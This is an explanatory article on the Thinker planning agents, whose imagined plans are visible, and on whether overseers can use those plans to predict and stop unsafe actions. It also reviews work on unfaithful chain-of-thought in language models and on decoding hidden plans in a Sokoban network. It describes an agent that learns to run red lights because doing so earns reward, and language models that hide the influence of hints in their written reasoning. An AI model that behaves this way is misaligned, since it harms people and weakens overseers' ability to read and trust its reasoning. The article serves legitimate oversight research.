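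This network beat every fixed search time in all five games tested. In Tetris it scored 45.6, against 27.6 for the best fixed time, and in Pac-Man 2,370 against 2,149. It tended to react at once when a ghost was close and to plan longest when the ghosts were far away. The search itself is ordinary MCTS with a perfect simulator, so the agent learns only when to plan, while Thinker learns only how.

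Chung moved on to language models. In *Thinker: Learning to Think Fast and Slow* (2025), he and his colleagues split answering a maths question into four stages. The model writes a quick answer, checks it, tries again at greater length if the check fails, and, during training, summarises a successful second attempt. Each stage has its own reward. Average accuracy on maths and science tests was 27.9% for one small model and 49.8% for another, compared with 24.9% and 45.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions.

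Like the 2023 method, whose name it shares, this method changes the task and lets a standard algorithm learn from it. Its summaries also parallel the base policy, because they are meant to teach the model to reach quickly what it first had to work out slowly. Without them, the accuracy of its quick answers fell from 26.8% to 24.8%, though its final answers were as good as before. But the model has no world model. It can skip the longer attempt when its confidence in its first answer is high, which gives it some control over its thinking time, but the method does not address the other two limits.

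The deterministic model is a more basic problem. Thinker's search tree relies on a given move from a given state always having the same result. If the result depends on chance, one branch has to represent several possible futures. Chung and colleagues tested this in the 2024 study by making a random quarter of the agent's moves in Sokoban fail. As the model predicted further ahead, the player gradually faded from the images, because the model couldn't predict where the player would be. The successors don't solve this. Wang considers only deterministic environments, and Muppidi and colleagues leave learned models to future work.

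Chung and colleagues say that planning in single moves is a fundamental limitation that no change of learning algorithm can remove. They propose letting the agent query the model with more abstract actions, each covering many moves. An experiment by Hanna and Corrado gives some idea of how that might work, though they don't present it as a remedy for Thinker. They first trained an agent to walk to either of two opposite corners of a grid, depending on which of two signals, A or B, it had last produced. It then had to visit both corners in order. The agent learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second, and it learned the task much faster than an agent that couldn't produce the signals. Each signal acts as a thought that sets off a series of moves. But the grid has only 25 squares, and the agent has no model for checking where a thought would lead.

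## What the visible plans reveal and whether they make the agent safer

Thinker's world model predicts whole images, so an observer can watch what the agent imagines before it makes a real move. Chung and colleagues illustrate this with one stage from a trained Sokoban agent. From the real position, the agent imagines four paths that push different boxes towards targets. The imagined images look almost exactly like real ones, and each path has a predicted return. The agent then follows the third path for its next five real moves, probably because its predicted return was high.

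No path can be longer than five moves, so the agent needed at least four paths to use up its 19 imagined moves. In this example it used exactly four, running nearly every path to its limit. Chung and colleagues analysed 20,000 stages to find out whether that was typical.

Chung and colleagues first looked at when the agent resets the model. For each path, they subtracted the estimated value of the starting position from the rollout return, which shows whether the path looks better or worse than the agent's usual play. The agent was more likely to reset after a bad path, especially one that left a box permanently stuck. MCTS instead returns to the start after every new position, whether good or bad. The Thinker agent usually went several moves past the last position it knew, and went deeper still when the depth limit was raised to ten. Its search is therefore deep and narrow, following a path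 until the path turns bad or reaches the limit. An early reset is a useful sign to an observer that the agent has probably rejected what it just imagined.

The paper then compares the agent's real moves with the results of its search. Most of the time, the agent chose the move with the most visits or the highest returns. Of the three hints, the maximum return matched its choices best. In one setting, MCTS picked the most visited move over 80% of the time, but only about half of those moves also had the highest return. The best path a Thinker agent found is therefore a better guide to its next move than the path it spent the most time on.

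### The safety argument

The 2023 paper presents visible plans as a way to understand the agent. In the 2024 study, Chung and colleagues argue that these plans could also prevent harm. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned to save time by running red lights. Someone who can predict that the car is about to run one can intervene in time. Chung and colleagues see such interruptions as a last resort, to be used alongside methods that train agents to respect safety limits or block forbidden actions. Prediction would also help other road users know whether the car will turn left or right.

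This argument doesn't imply that an agent with visible plans behaves better. Training gives a Thinker agent the same goal as any other agent on the same task, so if running a red light earns more reward, the agent will learn to plan to do so. The plans improve safety only if someone reads them in time, recognises the danger and can stop the agent.

Another program would often have to read the agent's plans, because a person couldn't do it in time. In the Atari experiments, the agent acts about 15 times a second, too fast for anyone to look through 19 images before each move. The 2024 study therefore tested whether a neural network could predict what an agent would do, with and without access to its plans.

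### How well plans predict actions

Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, each for 25 million moves. For each agent they then trained a separate network, the predictor, on up to 50,000 recorded moves and tested it on 10,000 others. The predictor always saw the current position and the move the agent had just chosen. In the main experiment, it also saw some of the agent's internal computation:

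| Agent | How it plans | What the predictor also saw |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Hand-designed search | The most visited imagined path |
| Thinker | Learned search | All imagined paths and tree representations |
| DRC | Implicitly, without a world model | Its memory after each internal pass |
| IMPALA | Not at all | The last layer of its image-processing network |

A prediction counted as correct only if it matched all five of the agent's next moves. With five possible actions per move, there are 3,125 possible sequences, so a random guess would almost never succeed. Access to the plans raised the predictor's accuracy for MuZero from 40% to 87%, and the gain for Thinker was similar.

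For DRC and IMPALA, the internal activations helped only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may just represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the gain, since IMPALA's activations also helped and IMPALA doesn't seem to plan.

Another experiment tested whether the predictor could tell if the agent would stand on a particular square within five moves. The square was a random empty one painted blue, which made no difference to the game. The plans of MuZero and Thinker again improved the predictions considerably. The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because the blue square doesn't affect the reward and the agents had learned to ignore it. This is an advantage for agents with a world model, because developers can train the model to predict things that the reward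 leaves out.

Chung and colleagues scored these predictions with the F1 score, which is high only if the predictor catches most of the events and most of its alarms are correct. Both matter for safety, and Chung and colleagues warn that false alarms could lead people to shut down an agent that was doing nothing wrong. In a made-up example, an agent does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 five-move stretches. A predictor that catches every case but also flags 1% of the harmless stretches would raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 stretches, ten of them false. Its F1 score would be only 0.17 out of 1.

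The gain in accuracy shows that the plans contain a lot of information about what the agent will do, but not that people can extract it from the pictures. The predictor was a network trained on thousands of examples, and for Thinker it received the tree representations as well as the images. Chung and colleagues did not try to stop an agent based on a prediction, which they leave to future work.

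### Simulating the agent instead

The next experiment weakens the case for visible plans. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, although neither agent used it. To make a prediction, they let the agent play five moves inside the model and gave the resulting path to the predictor. The predictions of both actions and events were more accurate than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans.

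This makes sense, because a simulation shows what an agent would do, rather than what it is considering in its plan. If the model is almost perfect, as it was here, the agent behaves almost the same way inside it as in the real game. So an overseer with a good model and a copy of the agent can predict its actions without seeing its plans.

Chung and colleagues didn't simulate MuZero or Thinker this way. These agents search before every move, so simulating five moves would have required a model that could predict ten moves ahead.

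A near-perfect model is a lot to ask for outside a puzzle game. Chung and colleagues point out that predicting what a self-driving car's camera will see is hard. They therefore repeated the tests under three conditions that made the model worse:

- **A smaller model.** Its images showed boxes passing through walls, and the blue square disappeared.
- **Random failures.** This was the test in which a quarter of the agent's moves failed.
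- **A misleading display.** The game showed the player up to one square away from its true position, and the player vanished from the model's predictions altogether.

Predictions of the agent's actions generally lost less accuracy when they were based on plans than when they were based on simulations. A planning agent can still find a sensible move if the model gets the values and rewards roughly right. A simulated agent has to react to the model's images, and if those look unlike anything it saw in training, it may behave in ways it never would in the real game. The evidence here is weaker because Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind per condition.

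Neither approach was consistently better at predicting events. A plan may correctly list the agent's next five moves but still be little help if the model no longer represents the blue square's position accurately. This matters for the safety argument because running a red light is an event, so an overseer needs to know both what the car will do and that the light will be red at the time.

### What the pictures leave out

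Even with a good model, the agent may imagine a path it doesn't intend to take. In Breakout, the agent sometimes missed the ball in its imagination and then hit it in the real game. Chung and colleagues explain that it was trying out different ways to deflect the ball and could avoid the ones that failed. By the same logic, a car that imagines running a red light may be finding out that it shouldn't. An observer who treated every imagined path as a plan would raise many false alarms. The agent also searches again before every real move, so it can drop a path halfway through. In the 2024 study, the predictor received all of Thinker's paths because nobody could tell in advance which one the agent would choose.

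The pictures also omit much of what goes into the final choice. The agent works from the tree representation, its memory and 9,216 numbers from the model's activations, not from the pictures. Chung and colleagues think it probably uses these activations in all its decisions, but they didn't investigate how. The agent may sometimes have settled on a move before it imagines anything. Planning improves its play on average, but this doesn't show that a particular search changed a particular move.

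The images can be incomplete, since a model trained with the feature loss alone may omit things that don't affect the reward. In the 2024 study, adding a pixel loss kept the blue square visible without Chung and colleagues having to specify that it would matter. But a pixel loss can miss small objects, such as the ball in Breakout. Both losses could miss an object that is both tiny and irrelevant to the reward, as might happen with a distant pedestrian if the reward measured only travel time.

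Language models raise a similar problem, since many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review tests in which researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Of two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than false, and that models mention the hint much more often when they have room to write more. How much the answer depends on the written reasoning also varies with difficulty. When Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed a number partway through a model's reasoning, the final answer was wrong about 4% of the time on school maths problems and 65% of the time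 on harder arithmetic. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could read a model's final answer from its activations well before the text revealed it, especially on easy questions. A Thinker agent might likewise settle on a move early and search anyway. But while written reasoning can give a wrong explanation of an answer, Thinker's images only record which moves the agent tried in its model and what the model predicted. That record is accurate even if we don't know why the agent chose as it did.

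### Reading the plans of a black-box agent

Chung and colleagues contrast Thinker with agents that plan inside a black box, such as DRC. Researchers have since found DRC's plans surprisingly readable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would track, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They trained probes, very simple classifiers, to read both from DRC's activations. When drawn as arrows on the board, the results mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute.

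To check that the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They then changed the activations so that the short route read as "never" and the first step of the long route as planned. When they edited the agent's own route, it took the long route and solved the level in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Editing the route of a box worked in 56–81% of cases. Random edits of similar size succeeded about a third of the time at best.

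These were simple, specially built levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on hard levels, with a different method of editing. Editing a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases on average, but editing the agent's direction did so in only 7%. Their probe could still predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Thinker's pictures stop after five moves, so an observer can predict further ahead from DRC's hidden plan than from Thinker's visible one. But Taufeeque and colleagues found little evidence that DRC weighs several plans against each other, while Thinker's display shows the alternatives and their returns.

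*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, also from FAR.AI, traces part of the mechanism. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state by hand and found that 59 of them store pieces of routes. Erasing the contents of those channels cut the share of levels solved by 58%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 11%. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, and if two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers couldn't make sense of 21 channels. They also found that earlier probes had relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan, so a decoded plan can be misleading too.

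This work took three papers on a small network of about 1.3 million parameters. DRC was also unusually easy to study because its activations are laid out like the Sokoban board, so the researchers could guess what to look for. It is unclear how well the approach would work for an agent whose task has no such layout. With Thinker, an observer can display the imagined moves in Sokoban or any of the Atari games without decoding anything.

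However, the work on DRC includes evidence that the Thinker papers lack. Bush and colleagues changed the DRC agent's plan and saw its behaviour change with it. Chung and colleagues showed that Thinker's choices match the returns it finds, but they didn't alter a return partway through a stage to see whether the agent would choose differently. Finding out how Thinker's network turns its search into a final choice would take the same sort of painstaking work that DRC required.
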